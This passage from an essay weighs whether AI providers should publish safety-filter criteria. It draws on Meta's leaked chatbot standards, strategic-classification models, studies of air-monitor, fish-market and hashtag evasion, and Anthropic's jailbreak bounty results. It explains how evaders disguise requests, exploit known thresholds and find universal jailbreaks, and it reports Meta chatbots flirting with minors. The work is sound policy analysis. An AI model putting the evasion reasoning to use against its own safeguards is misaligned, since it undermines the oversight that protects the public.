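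The leak showed that Meta's reviewers had approved romantic conversations with children. Earlier press reports had described Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, but a reader could have taken that for a malfunction. The children's parents had the strongest reason to object, but they could not have learned of the rule from any conversation. A lack of notice to the children doesn't explain what was wrong, because they did not need a warning that the chatbot might flatter them and no one was going to punish them for it.

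The rule also failed Kant's test in the way Luban thinks matters. It lasted only until a journalist asked Meta to defend it, and the disapproval that defeated it was justified. If the passages were a mistake, as Meta maintains, publishing them would have been an easy way to catch what its lawyers, policy staff and ethicist had missed.

Public officials reacted quickly. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), sent to Mark Zuckerberg on 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation into whether Meta's AI products harmed children and whether the company had misled the public about its safeguards. He demanded every draft and version of the standards, the specifications of Meta's classifiers and a list of known gaps. Senator Markey's office objected in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised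 them only because of Reuters. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and about a dozen other AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025).

Meta then made what it called interim changes. A spokeswoman admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025). The public learned about the new guidelines for contractors from Business Insider, which had obtained a copy (Engadget, *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*). In January 2026, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters altogether (Oreskovic, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, 2026).

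Meta also faced pressure from New Mexico, which was suing it over child safety on Facebook and Instagram and that month released internal company documents from the case. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents showed that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. Meta denied the state's claims. In March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million (Fortune, 2026), but the verdict concerned the safety of its platforms and did not depend on the chatbot standards.

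A lawsuit can reveal things that a published rule would not, such as who overruled whom, but it takes years and requires a state with enough evidence to sue. Publishing the standards would have let anyone object before a child used the product.

### The company's freedom to design its product

On one view, an AI provider may refuse any request and keep its rules private, just as a newspaper decides what to print without publishing its editors' guidelines and a toy maker doesn't owe the public its design notes. Kant's publicity test was also meant for governments, and it fits officials much better than private people, who often have good reasons to keep their affairs confidential.

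The Australian legal scholar Nicolas Suzor writes that large online platforms govern their users, and his book *Lawless* holds that legitimacy comes from the consent of the governed. His *Digital constitutionalism* (2016) argues that people should judge this private government by the values of the rule of law, asking whether it is consensual and transparent, whether platforms apply their rules equally and keep them fairly stable, and whether enforcement is fair and respects human rights. The contracts that bind users offer little of this. His *The responsibilities of platforms* examines the terms of service of fifteen of the largest English-language social networks and finds that every one gave the owner broad, unfettered discretion.

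Suzor's argument is weaker for AI models than for social networks because people can switch from Claude to another chatbot without leaving behind friends and photographs, as they would if they left Facebook. The duties to give notice and reasons therefore fall mainly on the few companies with the most capable models.

In another respect, AI companies bear more responsibility than social networks, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own product, while a social network mostly hosts what other people write. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, made this distinction when Reuters asked her about the Meta standards. She thought its legal consequences were unsettled, but that the two situations were clearly different morally.

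A company's freedom to design its product doesn't exempt it from criticism. If it publishes its filter criteria, it can keep enforcing them even when everyone objects, so publication reduces its control much less than a right of appeal or a regulator's veto would.

Users' freedom to switch providers is a better defence of a block they can see than of a hidden rule, because customers can only leave because of a rule if they know about it. Parents could not have moved their children from Meta's chatbots to a stricter product over standards they had never read, and a provider can't attract customers with better rules while every provider's rules are secret. Switching also does nothing for people who aren't customers, such as the member of the royal family in Meta's example.

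### Announcing that some details are secret

A provider could admit that it keeps some criteria secret and explain why. US agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this kind of secrecy can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the accepted grounds for it and some procedure checks its use. Sidgwick's doctrine differs because he wanted the practice of secrecy itself to stay hidden.

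Providers have a good defence for withholding detection signals if they are open about doing so. A provider can announce that it looks for disguised requests, that it won't describe the patterns because attackers would avoid them, and that someone independent reviews the patterns. Users then know what kind of information is being withheld and can dispute the reason.

The defence doesn't work for the rules themselves. Meta could truthfully have announced that it had unpublished standards for its chatbots, and nobody would have guessed what they allowed. Manes makes the same distinction with search warrants. Judges often keep a particular warrant secret until the police have used it, and few people mind, but a secret law on when the police may search would be intolerable. Similarly, an AI provider may keep its filter's patterns hidden as long as the public can see what the filter is meant to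 block.

Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 falls between the two cases because critics could criticize the published category but could not check whether the safeguard was catching the wrong people.

### Publishing rules that nobody can change

A published rule can look more legitimate than it is. Kant conceded that a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will punish rebels with death, because nobody can stop him. An AI company could likewise publish a harsh rule, ignore every objection and still get credit for transparency. The fifteen contracts Suzor studied were all public, but publication gave users no more say over them.

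Constitutional language may make this worse. *Faux ami*, whose title is the French term for a foreign word that misleads because it looks familiar, questions whether "digital constitutionalism" is a coherent idea. One of its examples is Google's internal system for deciding claims under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which gives a private company a role much like a court's. Other writers are more favorable to the project, and even *Against digital constitutionalism* grants that it makes intuitive sense as a response to the power of large technology companies. Citizens can usually amend a constitution or ask a court to enforce it, but Claude's users can do neither with the constitutions of its filters.

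Publication can still put pressure on a company when outsiders have no formal power over it. Neither Reuters nor its readers had authority over Meta's standards, but Meta changed them. The subject had a lot to do with that, however. An unfair rule about penetration testing would anger a few thousand professionals but probably wouldn't lead to a Senate investigation. For rules like that, publication does little unless the provider also has to respond to objections.

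AI providers could follow the model of government agencies, which give public reasons for their rules so that the people affected can assess them. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) notes that having to give public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. A provider could publish a proposed change to its biology rules, invite comments from biologists, and explain which comments it rejected and why. For its August 2026 rewrite, Anthropic consulted experts of its own choosing. An open process would be slower, and a provider that has just discovered a dangerous gap in its filter would have to close it first and ask for comments afterwards.

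### Filters that protect the provider's business

The case for outside scrutiny is strongest where a filter protects the company as well as the public. Anthropic's restrictions on frontier AI development and distillation have a public purpose, since recent models can speed up work on their successors and a distilled copy might have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. But they also stop Anthropic's competitors.

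A company may gain from drawing a filter against rival developers too broadly, whereas it loses money on an overly broad weapons filter because the biologists it wrongly blocks may take their business elsewhere. Lawyers have long held that nobody should be the judge in their own case, because a judge with a stake in the outcome may rule unfairly without meaning to, and because the losing side has no reason to trust even a fair ruling.

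Publishing the rule text is also less risky for these filters. Someone training a model on Claude's answers already knows he is doing it, and Anthropic's terms already forbid it, so a precise definition of distillation would tell him little he could use. Knowing the traffic patterns Anthropic uses to detect him would help him a great deal, but the company can publish the definition and keep those patterns secret.

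With the published text, outsiders could ask whether the restriction is wider than its stated purpose requires. A rule against helping to train the largest models has a plausible safety rationale. If it also covered a university group training a small model to study how language models learn, the group could point to the relevant line and ask what danger it prevents. To tell whether the company applies the rule equally to its own investors and commercial partners, outsiders would also need to know how often the filter blocks each kind of customer.

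A company may also restrict use for ordinary commercial reasons. Many software licences, for example, ban customers from using a product to build a rival. Such a rule isn't illegitimate merely because it protects revenue, but the company should identify it as commercial rather than present it as a safety measure, so that customers can bargain over it and competition authorities can examine it.

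## What disclosure gives to someone trying to evade a filter

A provider can publish its definition of distillation and keep its detection patterns secret. Deciding what to publish is harder for most criteria, because people respond to a published rule in different ways and only some of those responses defeat it.

Suppose a biology filter's published rule allows explanations of how a toxin affects the body but forbids methods for making it more potent. A researcher who meant to ask about potency reads the rule and drops the question. A curious reader asks for the most detailed explanation the rule allows. Both are following the rule. A third person still wants the forbidden method, and he evades the filter by wording his request so that the filter won't recognise it.

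Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, draw a similar distinction for algorithms in general. They define gaming as changing one's behaviour to alter an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic its designers want to measure. If an insurer estimates health from a fitness tracker, a customer who puts the tracker on his dog is gaming the estimate, but one who starts exercising isn't. For a safety filter, the characteristic is whether the answer would give forbidden help. The researcher and the curious reader both end up asking questions the provider meant to answer.

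A provider may worry that a curious reader could combine many allowed answers into something dangerous. In that case the rule allows too much, and the provider should tighten it. Hiding the rule might slow that reader down, but anyone who happened to ask the same questions would still get the answers.

The security argument against publishing the criteria is that they could show evaders what to hide from the filter, or how much hiding is enough.

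### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish encryption methods so that outsiders can look for flaws, and keep secret only the key, a short random number. If an enemy steals the key, the owner replaces it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher a wrong guess reveals nothing useful about the right one.

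A classifier has no such key. Its weights and threshold may be secret, but the sender learns something about where the line lies from every visible refusal. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding its June 2026 safeguard. Retraining a classifier takes much longer than changing a key and changes much less. The experiments by Gomez and colleagues suggest that most verdicts stay the same after retraining, so an old disguise may well still work.

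Designers can imitate a secret key to some extent. Bambauer and Zarsky list measures that designers use against gaming, including changing the model often, adding randomness, and making the model harder for outsiders to test. These measures reduce how long anything an evader learns stays useful, but they also make the filter harder for honest users to predict.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks, and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. They accept that some classifiers may still need it. For safety filters, Kerckhoffs's principle is most useful as a rule for testing. A provider should assume that attackers have read the rule text and check that the filter still works. Hiding the weights and detection signals can add protection, but the provider should not expect them to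 stay hidden forever.

### What a known line costs

In an early paper on strategic classification, the study of classifiers that people try to influence, Hardt and colleagues ask what a provider should do if secrecy fails completely. They describe a game in which the provider first publishes its classifier. Users see it and can then change their inputs, but they do so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance that is worth more to them than the effort of changing. The provider anticipates this and chooses the classifier that will be right most often after everyone has responded.

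Suppose a filter scores every request from 0 to 1, and the provider wants to stop evaders whose undisguised requests score 0.7 or more. Getting through is worth 1 to an evader, and he loses 0.5 for every 0.1 by which disguise lowers the score. The loss can be in how useful the request is to him. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, a spammer can remove the link to malicious software from his message, but the message is then worth much less to him.

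Suppose a filter blocks requests that score 0.7 or more, getting a request through is worth 1 to an evader, and each 0.1 he takes off its score requires effort equal to a loss of 0.5. If he knows the threshold, he can lower a score from 0.8 to just under 0.7 and still gain 0.5. Lowering a score by up to 0.2 is worth the effort, so requests that would have scored almost 0.9 get through. To stop every request that would have scored 0.7 or more, the provider has to block from 0.5. In general, if the provider wants to stop requests that would score t or more without disguise, getting through is worth v, and lowering a score takes effort equal to a loss of k per unit, it has to block from t − v/k.

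Lowering the filter's line from 0.7 to 0.5 turns harmless requests that score between the two into false positives. Suppose that of every million harmless requests, 500 score 0.7 or more and another 2,000 score between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower line raises the number of false positives from 500 to 2,500. The extra 2,000 are a safety margin that the provider needs only because evaders know exactly how the filter scores them. Someone whose harmless question scores 0.6 can reword it to get under the new line, but only if she knows how. Even then, the evaders' behaviour leaves her with a less useful question.

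The margin has to be wider the more evaders want the answer. If getting through is worth 3 to them, they can shift a score by 0.6, and the provider would have to block everything from 0.1 upwards, which would leave a filter few people would use. Against attackers who will put a lot of money or effort into evasion, a wider margin can't replace a classifier that is hard to fool.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is the provider's best response for a broad class of cost functions, and that a provider can find a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. On spam from a Brazilian review site, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. For general cost functions, however, they show that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric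 Definability* (2026) shows that people's responses can make a learnable class of classifiers unlearnable, even when the cost functions are very simple.

A provider also doesn't know how hard disguise is for each person. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that Hardt and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over when disguise is harder for some groups than for others. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), which uses spam as an example, the designer knows neither this difficulty nor people's true features, and has to improve the classifier round by round by observing what people do. AI providers are in a similar position, so they have to guess the margin and correct it later.

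In these models, a "known line" means that users know the whole classifier and can work out the score of any request before they send it. Someone who reads only that a filter blocks requests scoring 0.7 or higher can't do that, because they can't see how their request scores. The example is therefore an argument against publishing a classifier's weights or offering a tool that gives unlimited free scores, not against publishing the rule text.

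### A secret line and the risk of losing an account

Suppose the provider moves the line back to 0.7 and keeps it secret. Users can still estimate a request's score, but they think the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Each refusal carries a 10% chance of losing the account, so a person whose account is worth 10 loses an average of 1 per refusal. Disguising a request makes the answer less useful to an evader, but he bears that loss only if the request gets through.

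Suppose an evader doesn't know the filter's threshold and disguises a request that scores 0.8 so that it scores s instead. He believes that it will pass with probability (0.9 − s)/0.4, and the answer would be worth 1 − 5(0.8 − s) to him. At s = 0.7, he expects an even chance of gaining 0.5 or losing 1, which is an average loss of 0.25. Even his best attempt, at s = 0.65, has an average loss of about 0.22, so he gives up. If he had known that the threshold was 0.7, he would have gained 0.5.

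An evader with a disposable account worth 1 loses only 0.1 on average when the filter refuses him. If he plans one attempt at a time, the filter refuses his first attempt, at 0.74, and allows his second, at 0.66. The answer he gets is worth 0.3 to him. Secrecy has therefore made evasion less rewarding but hasn't stopped it.

Honest users face the same uncertainty. A biologist with a harmless question that scores 0.6 thinks she has a 75% chance of an answer worth 1. If her account is worth 10, she asks. But if her laboratory depends on an account worth 40, her average loss from a refusal is 4. Asking would then lose her 0.25 on average, so she doesn't, although the filter would have allowed the question.

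| | Known line at 0.7 | Known line at 0.5 | Secret line at 0.7, with suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader, request scores 0.8, account worth 10 | Gets through | Gives up | Gives up |
| Evader, request scores 0.8, account worth 1 | Gets through | Gives up | Gets through on his second attempt |
| Biologist, harmless question scores 0.6, account worth 10 | Gets an answer | Has to reword or go without | Gets an answer |
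| Biologist, harmless question scores 0.6, account worth 40 | Gets an answer | Has to reword or go without | Doesn't ask |

The secret line is better for most honest users than a known line at 0.5, and it stops the evader who values his account. But the threat of suspension deters people less when they have less to lose, and an attacker who opened his account that morning may have far less to lose than a laboratory. Secrecy works better when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the provider checks identities. It also works better when suspension follows a clear pattern of abuse rather than a few isolated refusals, because the biologist can then ask her question without fear of being suspended.

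The numbers also depend on the assumption that evaders don't share what they learn. If they do, they can estimate more precisely where the line is, and the advantage of secrecy shrinks. For example, a project in Germany collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company.

### When secrecy makes a classifier worse

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, who cite the SCHUFA project, ask whether a company gains by hiding a classifier that it has designed to resist gaming. They call the difference in error the price of opacity:

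price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the real classifier and f̂ is what users believe it to be. The first term is the error rate when people respond to f̂, and the second is the error rate when they respond to f. If the first is larger, the company would make fewer mistakes by publishing f.

This can happen because a company that expects people to improve their applications, such as a bank, will demand more than it otherwise would. Good applicants then have to make some effort to qualify, and if they misjudge the rule, they fall short. Even small misjudgements can matter, because people who change their applications tend to end up close to the line. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases the classifier's errors whenever the share of people whose verdict depends on whether they know the rule is more than twice the classifier's error rate when everyone knows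 it.

They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the American lending site Prosper, giving each simulated applicant a sample of past decisions to learn the rule from. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 past decisions. With small samples, the bank refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. One applicant learned the rule from her contacts on the site, most of whom the bank had refused. She changed an application that would have succeeded and lost the loan.

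A provider would make the same mistake if it lowered its line to 0.5 because it expected everyone to shift their scores, and then kept the line secret. Honest users who don't know how to reword their questions would face a filter built for people who do. The provider should therefore match the margin to what users actually know. When Ghalme and colleagues assumed that the company knew exactly what users believed, it could learn a good classifier despite the secrecy.

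Their result doesn't show that publication always reduces error. In some of their experiments, keeping the rule secret reduced it. They also count every mistake equally, whereas missing a request for a nerve agent is far worse than refusing a harmless one. A loan applicant who gets approved may be a good borrower, but an evader who learns to pass a weapons filter is as dangerous as before. The finding is strongest as a warning that secrecy can cause errors on honest users, who make up nearly all the traffic.

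*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews several other models, in which people have only partial knowledge of the classifier. In one, they see a version of it with random errors. In another, they see only the scores of people like themselves, and groups with less information end up with worse outcomes. A secret filter probably has a similar effect, since a biologist at a large institute can ask colleagues what gets through, while a student working alone can't.

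### Announcing where enforcement falls

Keeping a rule secret is different from keeping secret how closely it is enforced. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the economist Edward Lazear considers whether police should tell drivers where they will patrol. He concludes that secret locations work better when police are plentiful or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

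Suppose police can watch 10 km of a 100 km road, and speeding is worth $1 per kilometre to a driver. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on those 10 km and speed on the other 90. If the locations are secret, a speeding driver has a 10% chance of being fined on each kilometre. With a $20 fine, the expected fine is $2 per kilometre, so drivers obey everywhere. With a $5 fine, it is only $0.50, so they speed everywhere, and the police would have done better to announce their locations.

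Lazear's reasoning about patrols fits the slower checks behind a filter, such as human review of suspicious accounts, better than it fits a filter that screens every request. The filter withholds the answer instead of fining someone who already has it, while the slower checks can't cover every conversation closely. If losing an account is a heavy penalty, a provider does better to keep quiet about which conversations its staff will read. That secrecy deters users much less if they can easily replace their accounts.

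*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) argues that students who find learning hard should know exactly what a test will cover, or they may not study at all, while stronger students learn more from a vaguer description. Someone who asks an AI model about poisons twice a year is like the struggling student. She won't spend an afternoon working out a filter's limits, so she needs a short, exact statement of them.

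A provider can also announce that it sometimes reviews one category of requests much more closely, without saying when. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that short periods of unusually heavy policing at random times can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime, including in screening to deter terrorism.

Hiding how much each signal counts can also discourage people from concentrating on the easiest one. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this effect in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, using a model of an employee with two tasks. Only the employee knows which task is easier. He concentrates on that task if he also knows how the firm will reward each one, but if he is unsure which will earn more, he divides his effort more evenly and bears more risk. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which the uncertain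 scheme is better for the firm overall.

An evader who knew which sign of misuse a provider weighed most heavily could concentrate on hiding that one. If he doesn't know, he has to hide several, which is harder. A firm that hides how it judges its employees has to consider how much risk they will accept, but a provider has no reason to protect an evader from that risk. It does have to consider honest users, who might trigger the same signals by accident. Secret signals put them at less risk than secret rules do, because they rarely plan their questions around detection signals.

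### Which layers help an evader

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that a disclosure must meet four conditions before it can seriously increase harmful gaming. The algorithm must rely on a weak proxy, meaning something only loosely tied to what the decision maker cares about. The disclosure must concern features that people can change. Changing them must be worthwhile. The change must also improve the result without making the person deserve it. If any condition fails, they argue, policymakers should give little weight to the claim that disclosure would cause gaming. They therefore object to the common assumption in arguments for secrecy that a classifier's criteria must be published or withheld as a whole.

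They developed these conditions for decisions such as loans, jobs and parole, where people usually can't alter the records about themselves, such as a list of arrests. Users of an AI model write most of what the filter reads and can try again within seconds. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complex algorithms to be hard to game because people would have to understand how many features combine, but someone who can keep testing a filter doesn't need to understand it. The conditions on changeable features and low cost are therefore much easier to meet for filters, and the case for disclosure depends mainly on the other two.

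| Layer | What an evader could learn | Are all four conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Category names | What he already expects | No, because the names give him nothing to change |
| Rule text | Which answers the provider won't give | Seldom, if the rule depends on what the answer would contain |
| Boundary examples | Where the provider draws the line between similar requests | Seldom, unless the examples quote disguised requests |
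| Threshold and safety margin | The filter's strictness, but not how his request scores | Not from the number alone |
| Response | What he risks by trying | Only for exact limits, such as how many refusals lead to suspension |
| Detection signals | What gives him away | Usually |

Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision makers can generally disclose what an algorithm is trying to predict, because the people it scores have no control over that choice. For a filter, the closest equivalent to this prediction target is the rule text. If a rule forbids methods for making a toxin more potent, a person who changes his request to comply no longer gets the method. A rule that depended on what users said about themselves would be a much weaker proxy, since anyone can claim a profession, and a provider should improve such a rule before publishing it. Rule text can also contain detection signals, as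 the research classifier's instruction on ciphers does, but the provider can leave those lines out.

Publishing the rule text may save an evader some guessing about why the filter blocked an attempt, but it doesn't tell him how the filter will classify a particular disguised request.

Detection signals are often weak proxies for misuse. A sudden burst of similar requests may come from an attacker or from a teacher preparing an exam. An attacker who knows the pattern can avoid it without making his requests any less dangerous. If he knows the exact point at which the filter refuses, he can also stop just short of it.

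Cofone and Strandburg recommend that decision makers disclose, as lenders do, which features count but not how much each one counts. They admit that this isn't always possible for deep learning systems that process raw data, as safety filters do. No one can list the features a classifier has learned from raw text. They point out that a company can still describe where its training data came from. For a filter, that could mean saying how many examples came from real conversations and how many a language model wrote, without publishing the disguised examples.

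Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision makers have reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming, because secrecy can hide a poor proxy. A better proxy would make decisions more accurate and gaming harder. Anthropic's newer classifiers, which judge an answer together with the question, may be a better proxy, because an evader has to disguise the help he receives as well as the request. If that raised the effort of disguise in the worked example from 5 to 20 per unit, he could shift a score by only 0.05. The provider could then block from 0.65 instead of 0.5, even if everyone knew the threshold.

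## Evidence from cases where the rules or the checks were known

Cofone and Strandburg argue that someone who wants to break a rule gains much less from reading it than from learning how violations are detected. Hardly anyone has tested this on AI filters, but economists have tested a similar claim on polluters and fish sellers, who knew the rules they were breaking and could sometimes predict inspections.

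### A published calendar for air monitors

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air and judges each county by readings from local monitoring sites. In 1993 it estimated that running a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily readings and $21,000 with readings every sixth day. It therefore lets many sites take readings only every sixth day, and each year it publishes a calendar of those days on its website. Local governments and factories know the limit and the days when these sites will take readings.

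*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day between 2001 and 2013. The NASA satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. In each cycle it stayed level for five days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

The monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the dip. Zou found no dip near sites that ran every day, or near sites that measured other pollutants on a similar schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. When a site closed, the dip disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had probably been cutting emissions only on monitored days.

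The gap was much larger when a county was in danger of failing. It was over 7% after a month in which fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the annual average, and about zero when the air had been clean. If pollution at ground level followed the pattern in the satellite data, a gap of 7% would make the true six-day average nearly 6% higher than the monitor's reading. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy.

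Counties could do this because they knew the limit, the monitoring calendar and their own recent readings. Counties with daily monitors knew the same limit but showed no such cycle, so knowing the limit alone did not produce it. Counties could, however, use the limit to judge when a cleaner reading was worth the effort.

Zou doubts that a schedule of random monitoring days set in advance would stay secret from local polluters. More frequent checks worked better. Near sites that took readings every third day, the difference in pollution between days with and without readings was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance.

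### Inspections that fish sellers could predict

Researchers in Chile varied the schedule themselves, whereas Zou had to infer the effect of one that already existed. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. Sellers in street markets knew about the ban, but early in September 2015 about 43% of those in the control markets were selling hake.

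For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service, which sent inspectors to 83 of 106 groups of sellers, chosen at random. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 groups the inspectors kept to a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine. In the other 44 the researchers changed the days from week to week. The researchers then sent hired shoppers to the stalls to try to buy hake.

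| Inspections | Change in the chance that a stall sold hake, compared with markets without inspections |
|---|---|
| Predictable days | 6 percentage points lower, which could be chance |
| Unpredictable days | 19 points lower |
| Frequent | 7 points lower, which could be chance |
| Infrequent | 16 points lower |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable days is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), but the difference between frequent and infrequent visits may well be (p = 0.28).

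Each group of sellers rotated among several markets during the week, and the same seller sold more hake at the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors did not visit. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which market in each rotation to inspect.

Sellers also learned from the inspections how to get round them. Inspectors tended to be lenient about frozen hake, because sellers could claim it had been caught legally in August, and sellers could hide fresh fish in a cooler. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding it or selling it as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. Many admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. In markets far from any inspection, nobody used either trick. Sellers learned something from each visit, which could explain why frequent visits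 achieved less. The fisheries service has since made its choice of markets less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials.

The people who broke the rule in the United States and Chile already knew what it forbade. They broke it more successfully when they could tell when a check would come or what it would miss. The lesson about timing, like Lazear's argument about patrols, applies only to the slower checks behind an AI filter, but the one about loopholes applies to the filter directly, because evaders can learn from visible refusals much as the fish sellers learned from inspections.

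Another part of the Chilean experiment tested what happens when more people know the rule. The fisheries service sent letters to households in some neighbourhoods, put up posters and handed out 80,000 flyers asking people to respect the ban. In markets that had only this campaign, stalls were about 13 percentage points less likely to sell hake, which is close to the effect of inspections, and no seller hid or froze fish. Fish sellers depend on customers, and some customers stopped asking for hake. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from an AI model needs no one else's cooperation, so publishing the criteria could have a similar effect only if some users drop a request once they know the rule and the reason for it.

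### Hashtags that Instagram never listed

In the spring of 2012, Instagram began restricting hashtags that promoted eating disorders. It announced that it would act against such material but published no full list of the restricted tags, and researchers had to estimate when the restrictions began. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) checked the 200 most popular tags in their collection by hand. They found 17 that Instagram had blocked or placed behind a warning and that users had respelled in a total of 672 ways.

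Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed 2.4 million of these posts and compared them with 4,043 tweets from the same years, because Twitter had no such restrictions. About 52% of the Instagram posts contained an altered spelling, against 15% of the tweets. The share on Instagram rose by 13 percentage points after the restrictions began, while the share on Twitter showed no statistically significant change. The altered spellings also moved further from the originals over time. Instagram's figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers could not search for restricted tags and had to find posts through other tags. That would not easily explain why the share rose when it did, or why there was no similar rise on Twitter.

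Instagram users' evasion of the restrictions may not undermine the distinction between knowing what a rule forbids and knowing how someone checks, because they knew both. Instagram had told them only what kind of material it objected to, but anyone could learn how it was checking by searching for a tag to see whether it still worked. If the tag had stopped working and a version with one letter changed had not, the platform was evidently matching exact spellings.

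So the distinction holds, but it isn't the same as the one between what a company publishes and what it keeps secret. Instagram kept its list secret, but the check was so easy to work out that the list gave no lasting protection. A classifier that scores the meaning of a text is much harder to work out than a list of spellings, though people can still learn about it in the same way, by testing it repeatedly.

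The distinction between rules and detection signals also depends on how a company writes its rules. A list of restricted tags is both, and a person can obey every entry on it while promoting eating disorders under another spelling. If the company publishes the list, people learn which spellings to avoid. A provider could test each line of a filter's constitution the same way. If a user could comply with the line and still get the dangerous answer, the line describes a signal, and the provider should treat it as one, whatever document it appears in.

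Nobody can tell from the Instagram data whether publishing the list of restricted tags would have made the evasion worse. That would take a comparison with a platform that restricted the same tags and published the list. Disguised hashtags are also easier for a platform to find than disguised questions to an AI model. A misspelled tag is useful only if other people know to search for it, so Instagram's staff could find it too, but someone who disguises a question doesn't have to share the disguise with anyone.

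Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers drove the change, and that people went back to ordinary spellings the longer they stayed. One of several explanations they suggest is that some "newcomers" were people Instagram had banned, who returned with new accounts and altered their spelling more carefully. If so, these users learned from being banned to disguise their posts better.

### Trials in which the attackers knew the questions

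From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past a chemical-weapons filter on its website. Participants saw eight questions that the filter was meant to block and tried to get detailed answers to all of them. They could also read the chemical-weapons constitution in Anthropic's paper, so they had access to far more of the rules than ordinary users usually do.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on days six and seven. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked for every question. A second came close, but had to feed the model parts of an answer and adapt the technique to some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

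Four out of 339 is about 1.2%, and the true success rate may be lower. Anthropic's chart also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the total may leave out people who never got that far. On the other hand, one success is enough if that person shares the method. The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of all participants, and the winners may have needed only a small part of that.

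Two features of the trial made evasion easier than it would be in a product. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found. Participants got repeated feedback, as the fish sellers did from inspections, but they didn't face fines.

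In an earlier test of a stricter prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on ten known questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is more than any provider could ask its users to accept.

Neither test had a comparison group that didn't know the questions, so the tests can't show how much knowing them helped. It probably helped little, since a person who wants to make a chemical weapon already knows what he wants to ask. The results do show that a filter can block most attackers who know its subject, and that some will get through if they can keep trying.

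The outside testing announced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat the new cybersecurity filter, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Outside organisations that Anthropic engaged had not found one for long, multi-step tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a short initial period. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Knowing the published techniques apparently helped little, presumably because Anthropic also had access to them.

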